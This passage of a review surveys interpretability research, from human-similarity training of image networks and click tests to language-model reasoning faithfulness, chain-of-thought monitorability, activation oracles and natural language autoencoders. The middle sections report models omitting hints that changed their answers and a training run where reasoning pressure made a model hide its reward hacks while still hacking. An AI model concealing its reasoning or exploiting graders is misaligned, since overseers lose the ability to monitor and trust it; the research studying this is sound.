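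The gain came with a loss of seven percentage points in classification accuracy. The researchers also noticed that the tuned network's features responded to smaller areas, depended less on the surrounding scene and were less visually rich. They suggest that the loss of context may explain the lower accuracy.

The study had no control network that received the same amount of tuning without meaningful human judgments, so some of the gain may be unrelated to those judgments, as in the AligNet experiments.

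### Six networks compared

The second study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, appeared in May 2026. It covered two vision transformers trained on labelled pictures (ViT-S and the larger ViT-B) and four *foundation models*, which are networks trained on very large collections of data for use in many tasks. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants, who took either the click test or a second test in which they described features in words.

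In a short conference paper, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre reported the click results alongside each network's agreement with human similarity judgments, coarse-grained ones from THINGS and fine-grained ones from NIGHTS. The click scores below come from *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, which rounds them less.

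| Network | Click score | Coarse-grained agreement | Fine-grained agreement | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 47.5% | 85.2% | 78.2% |
| ViT-B (labels) | 86 | 50.6% | 83.9% | 78.9% |
| DINOv2 (pictures alone) | 71 | 41.9% | 86.8% | 84% |
| DINOv3 (pictures alone) | 79.6 | 43.3% | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| CLIP (pictures and text) | 79.7 | 50.7% | 83.5% | 78.2% |
| SigLIP (pictures and text) | 71.4 | 40.8% | 85.1% | 80% |

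All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised network of matching size, but the size of the gap depends on how the heatmaps are made. When the researchers rescored the same clicks using heatmaps from another method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind DINOv3 and CLIP.

The test may also favour networks trained on labels. Training on labels teaches a network to name the main object in an image, and the researchers chose features based on how much they contribute to naming ImageNet classes. If these networks' features cover the main object more often, a participant who always clicks on that object will score higher without understanding the features any better.

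Networks that performed better didn't tend to have more understandable features. The correlation between click scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, but with only six networks, a correlation this strong could easily arise by chance (p = 0.33). Click scores also had no significant correlation with how well the networks could divide a picture into labelled regions or tell which regions belong to the same object.

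A much larger comparison suggests the same thing. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants in the two-picture test with a program that matches new pictures to examples by visual similarity. Its scores for individual units correlated with people's at 0.80. Across 835 networks, better ImageNet classifiers tended to have units that were harder to understand. The program may have the same flaw as the original test, since it too can use the weakly activating examples.

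The researchers also followed one network through training. Its units became much easier to understand during the first pass through the data, then gradually harder as accuracy rose. The researchers saw no sign of the later recovery we would expect from Olah's conjecture. They suspect that the network first learned simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaced them with more complicated ones.

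### Which kind of match predicted understanding

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, networks that agreed more with people's coarse-grained judgments tended to have higher click scores. The correlation was 0.84 for THINGS (p = 0.036) and 0.71 for the coarse-grained questions in Levels, though the second was not significant (p = 0.11). Fine-grained agreement did not correlate significantly with click scores (−0.41 for NIGHTS and 0.20 for Levels). The neural harmonizer trains networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, but this kind of agreement did not correlate significantly with click scores either (0.14).

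This result makes sense because a network that groups lizards with other animals is more likely to have features that follow categories people already know. Judgments about which of two pictures of a dog looks more like a third may have little effect on those categories.

But six networks is a very small sample. The paper calls 0.84 a rank correlation, but it is the ordinary correlation between the scores in the table. Their rank correlation is 0.77, and about one random ordering in ten would produce a value at least that far from zero. The paper also compares eleven properties of the networks with three measures of understanding. Even if none of the properties mattered, one or two of the 33 correlations would probably have p-values below 0.05.

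Some pairs of networks don't fit the pattern well, so something besides agreement with people's coarse-grained judgments must also affect scores on the click test. CLIP and ViT-B agree with those judgments almost equally, but ViT-B scored about six points higher on the test. DINOv3 scored about nine points higher than DINOv2, although its agreement was only 1.4 points higher.

### Describing features in words

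A participant can click in the right place while misunderstanding what the feature responds to. For example, someone who thinks a feature responds to a dog's face may score well even if it responds only to the eyes. In the second test of *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants saw the same explanations but wrote a short description of the feature, then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The paper calls what this test measures *semanticity*.

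They scored the descriptions for *plausibility* and *agreement*. Plausibility is how well a description fits the parts of the nine example photographs where the feature responds most strongly. It is calculated as a cosine similarity using CLIP, a network that compares text with pictures. Unrelated pictures and descriptions score 0.19 on average. Agreement is how similar different participants' descriptions of the same feature are, as measured by a network that compares sentences.

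| Network | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The supervised networks scored higher again. Across the six networks, both scores correlated with the click scores at over 0.8, so the click results probably don't just reflect skill at pointing. CLIP is an imperfect choice for scoring, particularly since it is also one of the networks being tested. But with each of six other scoring networks, ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models, and SigLIP scored lowest of these five.

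Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though it came last on the click test and on agreement, and second to last on plausibility. People can therefore feel sure they know what a feature represents and be wrong, just as an explanation can be convincing but unfaithful. Studies that only ask volunteers how interpretable a feature seems, as the FaCT study did, could miss this problem.

### Locality as a rival explanation

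Features that respond to a small part of a picture may be easier to understand, whether or not the network groups things as people do. If a feature responds only to a dog's ears, its heatmaps highlight the ears, but when a feature responds to half the scene, the participant has to guess what the dog, the grass and the fence have in common.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* measures this property, called locality, with a formula applied to each heatmap:

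$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Here x is the list of the heatmap's n pixel values, ‖x‖₁ is their sum, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, the values 1, 1, 1, 1 give H = 0 because the feature responds equally everywhere, while 1, 0, 0, 0 give H = 1. The formula ignores the pixels' positions, so two active pixels in opposite corners get the same locality score as two neighbouring ones.

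Networks with more local features tended to score higher on every measure. The correlation was 0.91 with click scores, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Coarse-grained agreement had a lower correlation with click scores, 0.84, but with six networks the difference means little. The paper acknowledges that locality and coarse-grained agreement may rise together, in which case the data can't separate their effects.

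Locality would also explain why DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored higher than DINOv2 despite similar coarse-grained agreement. It could explain the gain in the first study too. That study's tuning used fine-grained judgments, which had no predictive value across the six networks, but it also appeared to make features more local.

Another possible explanation is that the benefit appears only at higher levels of agreement with the NIGHTS judgments. Agreement ranged only from 83.5% to 87.8% across the six networks, so such a benefit wouldn't show up in that comparison, but tuning raised DINOv2's agreement to 95.5%. Tuning might also have improved coarse-grained agreement. The first study assessed locality by looking at the features and did not report the tuned network's agreement with THINGS. Researchers could calculate both the locality of the tuned network's features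 and its agreement with THINGS without new participants.

There is also some evidence against locality. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's activity was in one place and how easy the unit was to understand. But they compared individual units within networks using the two-picture test, in which participants aren't asked where a unit responds. Locality may matter more in the click test, where they are. Participants in the 2026 tests also see heatmaps, and a small bright spot on a heatmap is a clearer hint than a diffuse glow. Some of the benefit may therefore come from clearer explanations rather than from features that are easier to understand.

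If locality is what makes matched representations easier to understand, network designers might get understandable features without collecting human judgments. But a local feature, such as one that responds to V shapes, needn't correspond to a shared concept.

### From features to decisions

The researchers needed a sparse autoencoder to find features to test even in the tuned network, so similarity training doesn't remove the need for post hoc interpretability. The results therefore describe a network and its autoencoder together. The six autoencoders captured between 71% and 90% of the variation in activations, and the tests don't cover the rest.

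Retraining an autoencoder from a different random start can also produce different features. For CLIP and DINOv3, only about half of the features had a close match in a second autoencoder. Counting only the features that reappeared changed each network's click score by at most 3.3 points, so this instability doesn't explain the main results.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) argues that researchers also have to test separately whether an autoencoder's features match human concepts. In an exploratory comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues found that autoencoder features were not systematically easier to understand than a network's original units.

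Automatic measures cannot yet safely replace human tests. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had language models describe image features and predict from the descriptions where the features would respond. They scored these predictions and checked the score in a user study. Standard measures, such as how few features are active at once, did not correlate with this score or with one another.

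Understanding a feature is also only part of understanding a decision. The click test used features that mattered to an answer, which partly addresses the use condition. But the answer came from a classifier the researchers had added, and they estimated each feature's contribution instead of removing the feature to see what changed. Many other features contributed too. A participant who correctly locates a dog's ears may still not know whether the network would call the animal a wolf if the ears were hidden.

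The occlusion test comes closer to testing this, because participants had to predict the effect of a change. They were right 67% of the time, compared with 60% without examples, which suggests that recognizing what a unit responds to is only of limited help. But participants were asked only about the unit's own activation. To test whether people understand a decision, researchers would have to ask them how the network's answer would change.

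### How to separate locality from alignment

Data from the first study may already allow a partial test. Researchers could pair features from the original and tuned versions of DINOv2 that have the same locality, then compare their click scores. If the tuned network's advantage disappeared, locality would probably explain most of it, but if it remained, something else about the tuning must have helped. Features with equal locality may still differ in other ways, so a firmer answer requires changing locality and alignment separately.

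One way to do this is to train four versions of the same network:

| | Locality unchanged | Locality increased |
|---|---|---|
| No human judgments | Original network | Trained to have more local features |
| Coarse-grained human judgments | Trained to match people, with a penalty for changing locality | Trained for both |

Coarse-grained judgments are the better choice here because they are the kind that predicted understanding across the six networks, and AligNet provides a way to train on them. For locality, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* suggests training objectives that promote local features. In related work, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that training a network with a penalty that encourages sparse activations improved computed measures of interpretability.

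New participants would then take the click test and the description test on all four networks. If locality alone matters, they should do about equally well on the two networks in the right-hand column, and better on both than on the two on the left. If coarse-grained alignment matters by itself, they should do better on the bottom-left network than on the original, even though the bottom-left network's features are no more local.

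The experiment would also need a fifth network, trained on shuffled human judgments, to show whether any benefit comes from the content of those judgments. Some participants should take the click test without any explanation, to measure how well people score by clicking on the main object. The researchers should also compare the networks' accuracy, because a network might become easier to understand by losing features that made it accurate.

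## Judging explanations that language models give in words

Researchers have to search an image network for human concepts or train the network to use them, but they can ask a language model to explain its answer in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how a language model takes in and produces words but works with long lists of numbers in between. The model's explanation of its answer is one more output, and it may not report the calculation that produced the answer.

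This applies to the reasoning a model writes before it answers, the explanation it gives of a decision afterwards, and sentences a second model produces from the first model's activations.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Each token a language model writes depends on the text before it. Developers train reasoning models to write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. These steps can therefore affect the answer, unlike a justification written afterwards. To find out whether they do, researchers cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or reword it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in tests of this kind on Claude models, the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

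Even reasoning that affects the answer can omit something important. The hint test looks for such omissions. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the crocodile's closest living relative:

1. The researcher asks the question and the model answers "bird", which is correct.
2. She asks again, adding that a biology professor believes the answer is "lizard".
3. If the model now answers "lizard", she counts the hint as having influenced it.
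4. She checks whether the reasoning mentions the professor.

The reasoning might include only the fact that crocodiles and lizards are both scaly reptiles. A reader would understand this and probably find it convincing. But the model could have used the same fact the first time, when it answered "bird", and the new element was the professor's hint. If hints change 30 answers and the hint appears in the reasoning for 12 of them, the model's faithfulness rate is 12/30, or 40%.

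In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so brevity alone doesn't explain why the models left out the hints.

Young repeated the test with 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were not clearly related to model size.

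Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, and the rate at which it acknowledged hints rose from 39% in the older study to 74.8% in the newer one. This rise is not enough to conclude that models became more faithful. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the newer study used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and that the model itself may have changed.

The rates also depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young's main method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In a second method, any telltale phrase counted as an acknowledgment, and three other language models judged the remaining cases.

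| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, main method | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data file lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

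The two methods' results differ most for the expert hint. Models nearly always mentioned the expert, but Claude judged that their reasoning relied on the expert only about half the time. In the other cases, a model may have noted the professor's opinion and then given a different reason for agreeing. A reader would then know that the hint was there, but not that it had changed the model's answer.

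The hint test covers only influences that a researcher thought to plant, and only cases where the answer changed. Some of those changes may be accidental, since rewording alone can change a model's answer. Another approach needs no hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter. At least one of the two arguments must be wrong, and something other than the arguments probably decided the answer.

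### What makes written reasoning less informative

A model's stated reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. A company that runs an AI agent may only need to know whether the agent is about to cheat. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's reasoning can reveal this far better than watching its actions and outputs alone. *Monitorability* is how accurately an observer can predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes predicting why a model gave an answer from predicting which steps it took, such as whether it applied a particular theorem. The hint test measures only the first kind of prediction, so a model that does badly on it could still record its steps well.

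OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two properties that should make a model's reasoning less informative. The first is how much the model can do without writing any reasoning, because a model that can solve a problem this way may leave out the steps that mattered. The second is controllability, or how well the model can change what it writes in its reasoning when told to, because a model that can do this could hide those steps.

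The ability to solve problems silently improved as the underlying models got better at predicting text. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity. For a text of N tokens w₁ to w_N, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity because it makes models more capable, so models becoming harder to monitor is a side effect of ordinary progress. Some changes in architecture also made models harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute found, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

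Controllability could increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and with training on text written by other models. The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed, though. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that controllability fell quickly as models received more training after the initial stage. This later training normally includes reinforcement learning, so the effect may depend on what the training rewards. The November study calls both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

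Rewarding or penalising the reasoning is a more direct danger. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an experiment from the safety report on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning, the share of reward hacks (exploits of flaws in the grading) that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The comparison suggests that the pressure taught the model to mention its hacks less often, while it continued to hack.

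Developers may also be able to train models to make their reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training. The reward doesn't by itself keep words to their ordinary meanings, because a private code could in principle carry just as much information as plain English. In their tests, however, observers who read the reasoning got better at predicting unsafe answers.

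### A model's account of its own decision

Users often see only the final reply, or ask for an explanation afterward. If someone asks the model why it chose "lizard", it generates new text that fits the conversation. Its earlier activations can still affect this text, so an accurate report is possible. But ordinary training rewards explanations that people find good, and "both are scaly reptiles" seems good to anyone who can't see the calculation. The same problem arises in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a second program that learns to justify a model's decisions, although here the model is explaining its own.

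In Young's study, a rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning, compared with 28.6% of their final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the acknowledgment. But the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so they had no reason to discuss hints in a short reply. Whatever the cause, the result still shows that a user who reads only the reply will usually miss the hint's influence. Asking each model directly what had changed its answer would be a better test of self-report.

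Researchers can test whether a model can report its internal states by inserting a known concept, so that they know what the correct report would be. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Jack Lindsey that add a known direction to a model's activations and find that the model can sometimes identify what it represents. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider evidence on introspection as mixed. Success in such a test would make a model's reports more credible, but a model that can name an injected concept may still give a wrong explanation of why it preferred one answer to another.

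### Translating activations into sentences

Researchers can train a second language model to read the first one's activations instead of relying on the first model's own account. Pan and colleagues (2024) gave the name LatentQA to the task of answering questions in ordinary language about what a model's activations contain. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained general-purpose models to do this task.

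To ask whether a model regards a film review as favourable, a researcher runs the review through the model and records its activations at one layer. She then gives the oracle a prompt with the question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the recorded activations v are added to the oracle's own activations h, after rescaling to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

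The oracle starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will interpret, so it can already make some use of them. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples. Some asked about instructions the model had received, some asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked the oracle to predict the words just before or after the ones where the activations were recorded.

They then tested the oracles on 20 models, each of which had learned to help a user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, models followed a hidden instruction, and the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The improvement was large in the first test and small in the second, but the oracle still missed the secret word about four times out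 of five, so it is not yet reliable.

### Was the translator guessing from the prompt?

A translator can give the right answer without detecting anything about the other model's calculation. Suppose the other model processes the words "the United States" and the translator is asked which currency that model associates with the country. The translator might find "dollar" in the activations, or it might infer from them that the text mentioned the United States and supply "dollar" from its own training.

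Li and colleagues tested this with six kinds of factual question from earlier studies. They compared a translator trained on LatentQA with the same underlying model, Llama 3.1, without access to activations. In one condition Llama received the original text, and in another it received a text that a separate program had reconstructed from the activations.

| What the answering model received | Average accuracy |
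|---|---|
| Activations | 64% |
| Original text only | 64% |
| Text reconstructed from the activations | 64% |

Access to the activations gave no advantage on these questions. The translator may have been reading the other model's knowledge from them, but the test can't show that it was.

Li and colleagues therefore invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and taught the facts about them to one model only. The translators got none of these facts right, although the model they were reading had learned them. When the researchers taught the facts to the translator too, its accuracy rose to an average of 24%. But when they taught the facts only to the translator, it still averaged 27%, although a faithful translator should have had nothing to report. Since each question had at most ten possible answers, some of these successes could be luck.

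Results from activation oracles partly address this criticism. The secret word appears neither in the prompt nor in the oracle's training, so the oracle can't get it by reconstructing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also report recovering biographical facts that only the model under study had learned. The hidden-instruction test is a weaker check, because the prompt contains the instruction in encoded form, which a translator could in principle decode.

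In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce guessing during training. They split a model's written reasoning in two, recorded activations from the first part and asked the oracles about the second. They chose questions that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part alone. Together with other changes, this raised the oracles' score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, after adjusting for chance.

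These oracles still often give made-up answers, but repeated sampling can help. In one version of the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but this left about 80% of cases without an answer. Agreement is also weaker evidence when an oracle is strongly biased toward one answer, because it could repeat the same wrong guess ten times.

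### Descriptions that must rebuild the activations

Questions with known answers are in short supply, because researchers seldom know what a model's activations contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the need for them with a natural language autoencoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses activations and then rebuilds them, but the compressed version is a passage of English. One model, V, turns activations h into a description z. Another, R, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training minimises the average of

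$$\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

A vague description does badly because it fits many different activations. The trained autoencoders recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The formula doesn't require people and R to interpret the description the same way, so the two models could encode information in punctuation or odd word choices and still score well. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries, then penalised large departures from that starting point. This makes such encoding less likely but doesn't rule it out.

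In one case, the descriptions led researchers to a problem in the training data, which they could check independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the user's first language being Russian. The researchers then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

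The researchers also tested whether changing a description would change the model's output. Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and used R to turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference to Claude's activations. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended, for example to "a ferocious mouse". This is evidence that the description refers to something that affects the output. But the edit adds a mouse as well as removing the rabbit, so some of the effect may come from pushing the model toward mice.

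The descriptions also contain false details. For example, a description of a text about a dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They use the descriptions to form hypotheses and then check these by other methods, which is a sensible way to treat any fluent account of a network.

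### Explanation through dialogue

People rarely understand something complicated from one description. They ask questions, and a good teacher notices what they have misunderstood. In 2025 Been Kim, who had helped to develop concept activation vectors, proposed with colleagues that language models should explain themselves in this way. In agentic interpretability, as they call it, the model keeps track of what its user knows and adapts its explanations, so that the user understands the model more accurately as the conversation goes on.

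The idea addresses the common-understanding condition better than a fixed label can. If a user doesn't count birds as relatives of reptiles, a model could discover this and explain the family tree before it discusses crocodiles. Kim and colleagues also hope models could teach people new concepts.

Dialogue can make a false explanation more persuasive. A model that learns what its user finds clear also learns what the user will believe, and each follow-up answer can make the explanation more coherent without making it more faithful. Li and colleagues warn of an "illusion of interpretability" even with translators that have access to activations. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be unsuitable for high-stakes cases where a model might be deceptive, and that it is hard to evaluate because the user's responses are part of the method.

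Researchers could evaluate these explanations by testing how well users predict the model's answers, rather than by asking how satisfied they are. After a conversation about crocodiles, a researcher could ask a user what the model will answer if a professor endorses "turtle", then run the model to check. If users who had talked to the model predicted no better than users who had only seen its past answers, the conversation would have taught them little about the model. Users' confidence would be a poor substitute for testing their predictions, as the tests on image features showed.

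### Shared vocabulary and shared representation

A model shares people's vocabulary if it uses words as they do, and shares their representations if it encodes things in a similar way. Neither guarantees the other. After AligNet training, an image network places lizards near dogs, much as people do, but it has no words. Llama 3.1 can write sensible sentences about coffee, yet one of its features groups coffee with coffins because of their spelling.

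A language model can use the right words without representing the concept as people do, because training on text directly rewards only the words. Language models do share many human categories, and a shared representation is one way to produce the right words. But a model can also produce them by relying on spelling, common phrases, or a mixture of features that no person would group together. When a separate model translates the first model's representations into words, the explanation can also fail to match because it comes from a different model than the one it describes.

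A model can share a representation with people and still explain its answer unfaithfully. The model that answered "lizard" may represent reptiles as a zoologist does and still have chosen its answer by following the professor. Its fluent use of the word "reptile" shows neither that it has the concept nor that the concept determined its answer, so researchers need to test its features the same way they test an image network's.

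## Handling concepts that only one side has

If a network relies on a concept that people lack, anyone explaining it has to use the nearest familiar word, and readers will then expect the wrong things of the network.

Been Kim of Google DeepMind pictures the problem as two overlapping circles, one containing everything people can represent and the other everything machines can. Shared concepts lie in the overlap, and concepts that only one side has lie outside it. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim illustrated the machine-only region with move 37 from the second game of the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators found the move very strange, but it turned the course of the game. Kim wants to enlarge the overlap by developing a language that people and machines can both use.

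Networks and people often share a concept only in part. For example, one image classifier's "animal" dimension also covered cages and mesh, so it only partly matched the human concept.

### Whether existing words are enough

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words to understand AI. They start from the premise that people and machines conceptualize the world differently, and expect close inspection to reveal differences even between concepts that seem shared. They therefore treat understanding a network as a communication problem, which people often solve by coining a word.

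They also think that familiar words lead researchers to see human concepts where there are none. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose value tracked whether a text was favourable. A new name, such as "sentiment-M" for the machine's version, would remind readers that the unit probably differs from what they call sentiment. Researchers would still have to find out how it differs.

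A useful word also needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys almost nothing. Chess terms such as "fork" and "pin" fall in between, and they let players discuss a position without listing every piece.

One view that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim dispute is that scale will close the gap between models' concepts and people's, because models that could barely write a coherent paragraph have been followed by ones that write good poems and code. They reply that people will still be unable to reason about adversarial examples, and that systems with superhuman abilities will widen the gap. The evidence so far doesn't support the view that scale is enough, since larger image networks and language models matched people little better than small ones. But superhuman ability needn't involve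 new concepts. For example, a chess program can beat people by calculating further ahead with concepts people already have.

Another view is that existing words suffice because a long description can express whatever a single word can't. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be possible, but point out that describing a house every time instead of saying "house" would be awkward, and that we couldn't form words like "houseboat". With this reply, they give up the strong claim in their title, since it makes new words a matter of convenience. A better reply is that people have to understand a concept before they can describe it, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that nobody yet understands the general concept behind move 37.

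Some people would prefer a complete map of a network's features and circuits, the groups of connected units that carry out each part of the calculation. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim object that such maps don't scale well to large models. They add that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still don't understand the worm. The point about size is convincing, because even a single word can activate too many neurons to read about. The comparison with the worm is weaker, because researchers can record and change every value in a network. Nobody could read a whole map, but researchers could consult part of it to check whether a network used the concept an explanation names. New words don't replace that check, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that their approach doesn't solve the problem of faithfulness.

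### Detecting a missing concept

Before anyone can learn a missing concept, they need some sign that it exists. Parisini and colleagues look for one in concept bottleneck models, which can use only the concepts their designers listed. The sign is *concept frustration*, which occurs when an unlisted concept that matters to the task makes the relationships among the listed concepts contradictory.

Their example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. At the equator, each pole is about 10,000 km away. If the traveller goes 1,000 km north, the distances become 9,000 and 11,000 km, so one falls as the other rises. If the traveller instead tunnels from the equator halfway to the Earth's centre and measures both distances along a sphere at that depth, both fall to 5,000 km, which makes no sense to someone with no concept of depth.

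We can express the contradiction with signs. Each distance has a negative relationship with depth, so the two should fall together as depth increases. Multiplying the two negative signs therefore predicts a positive relationship between the distances, but the traveller knows from experience on the surface that it is negative.

To find such contradictions in a model, Parisini and colleagues compare directions in its activations. Let Z_rl be the similarity between the directions for two listed concepts, r and l. Let S_rj and S_lj be their similarities to entry j in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, which may represent an unlisted concept. The three are frustrated if

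$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj})$$

For example, if Z_rl is −0.6, S_rj is −0.8 and S_lj is −0.5, the left side is negative and the right side is positive, so the three are frustrated. The strength of the conflict is the size of the product on the right, here 0.4. The score for a pair of listed concepts is the strongest conflict that any dictionary entry causes, and the model's score is the average over all pairs.

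Ordinary cosine similarity gives every direction equal importance, although many have nothing to do with the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore train an ordinary classifier on the same activations and base their measure of similarity on

$$\langle q,d\rangle = \operatorname{average}\big[\,p(1-p)\,(g\cdot q)(g\cdot d)\,\big]$$

where q and d are two directions, p is the classifier's probability of answering "yes" to an input, and g records how quickly its score changes as each activation changes. Two directions are similar on this measure if moving along either of them pushes the answer the same way. The average covers only inputs about which the classifier is unsure, and p(1 − p) gives most weight to those near 50%. They then rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1.

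One test of the measure used a simulated treasure hunt. Models received a signal that encoded a position and had to predict whether a treasure lay within a fixed distance of a reference point. The listed concepts were the distances to the poles and did not include depth. Across 50 simulations of each kind of Earth, frustration was significantly higher on a round Earth than on a flat one with the task-aligned measure (p = 0.0054), but not with ordinary similarity (p = 0.118).

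The simulation is a looser test of the definition than one would expect from the story. The treasures on the round Earth lay at every depth from the surface to the centre. Across them, the two distances have a slight positive correlation (about 0.14) because both change together with depth. The distances are negatively correlated only among points at similar depths.

The method can miss a concept that matters to the task if it is unrelated to the concepts on the list. On the flat Earth, for example, depth still affects whether the treasure is within reach, but it has no relationship with either distance and so causes no frustration.

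Frustration can reduce a bottleneck model's accuracy. Parisini and colleagues derive a formula for the best accuracy that a classifier can reach using only the listed concepts, assuming linear relationships and normally distributed values. In a simple case, one listed and one unlisted concept contribute equally to the answer. If the listed concept has a variance of 1, b is the covariance between the two, and v is the variation in the answer that the listed concept can't predict, the formula becomes

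$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{|1+b|}{\sqrt v}\right)$$

With v = 1, accuracy is 75% if the two concepts are unrelated, 81% if b is 0.5, and 65% if b is −0.5, because the unlisted concept then tends to cancel the effect of the listed one. In 600 artificial datasets, bottleneck models were less accurate when the unlisted concepts conflicted with the listed ones than when the unlisted concepts reinforced them. The models also predicted the listed concepts less accurately when there was a conflict. Ordinary classifiers showed no significant difference, so the conflict had not made the task harder.

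The researchers then tried two real tasks. One was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment were opposed, but both rose with a third concept, the intensity of the sentiment. The other was to distinguish gulls from terns using white upperparts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. White upperparts and a gull-like shape tended to occur together, but a solid wing pattern was positively related to white upperparts and negatively related to a gull-like shape. In both tasks, frustration between the first two concepts fell when the researchers added the third to the list (p = 0.0488), while the ordinary measure showed no difference.

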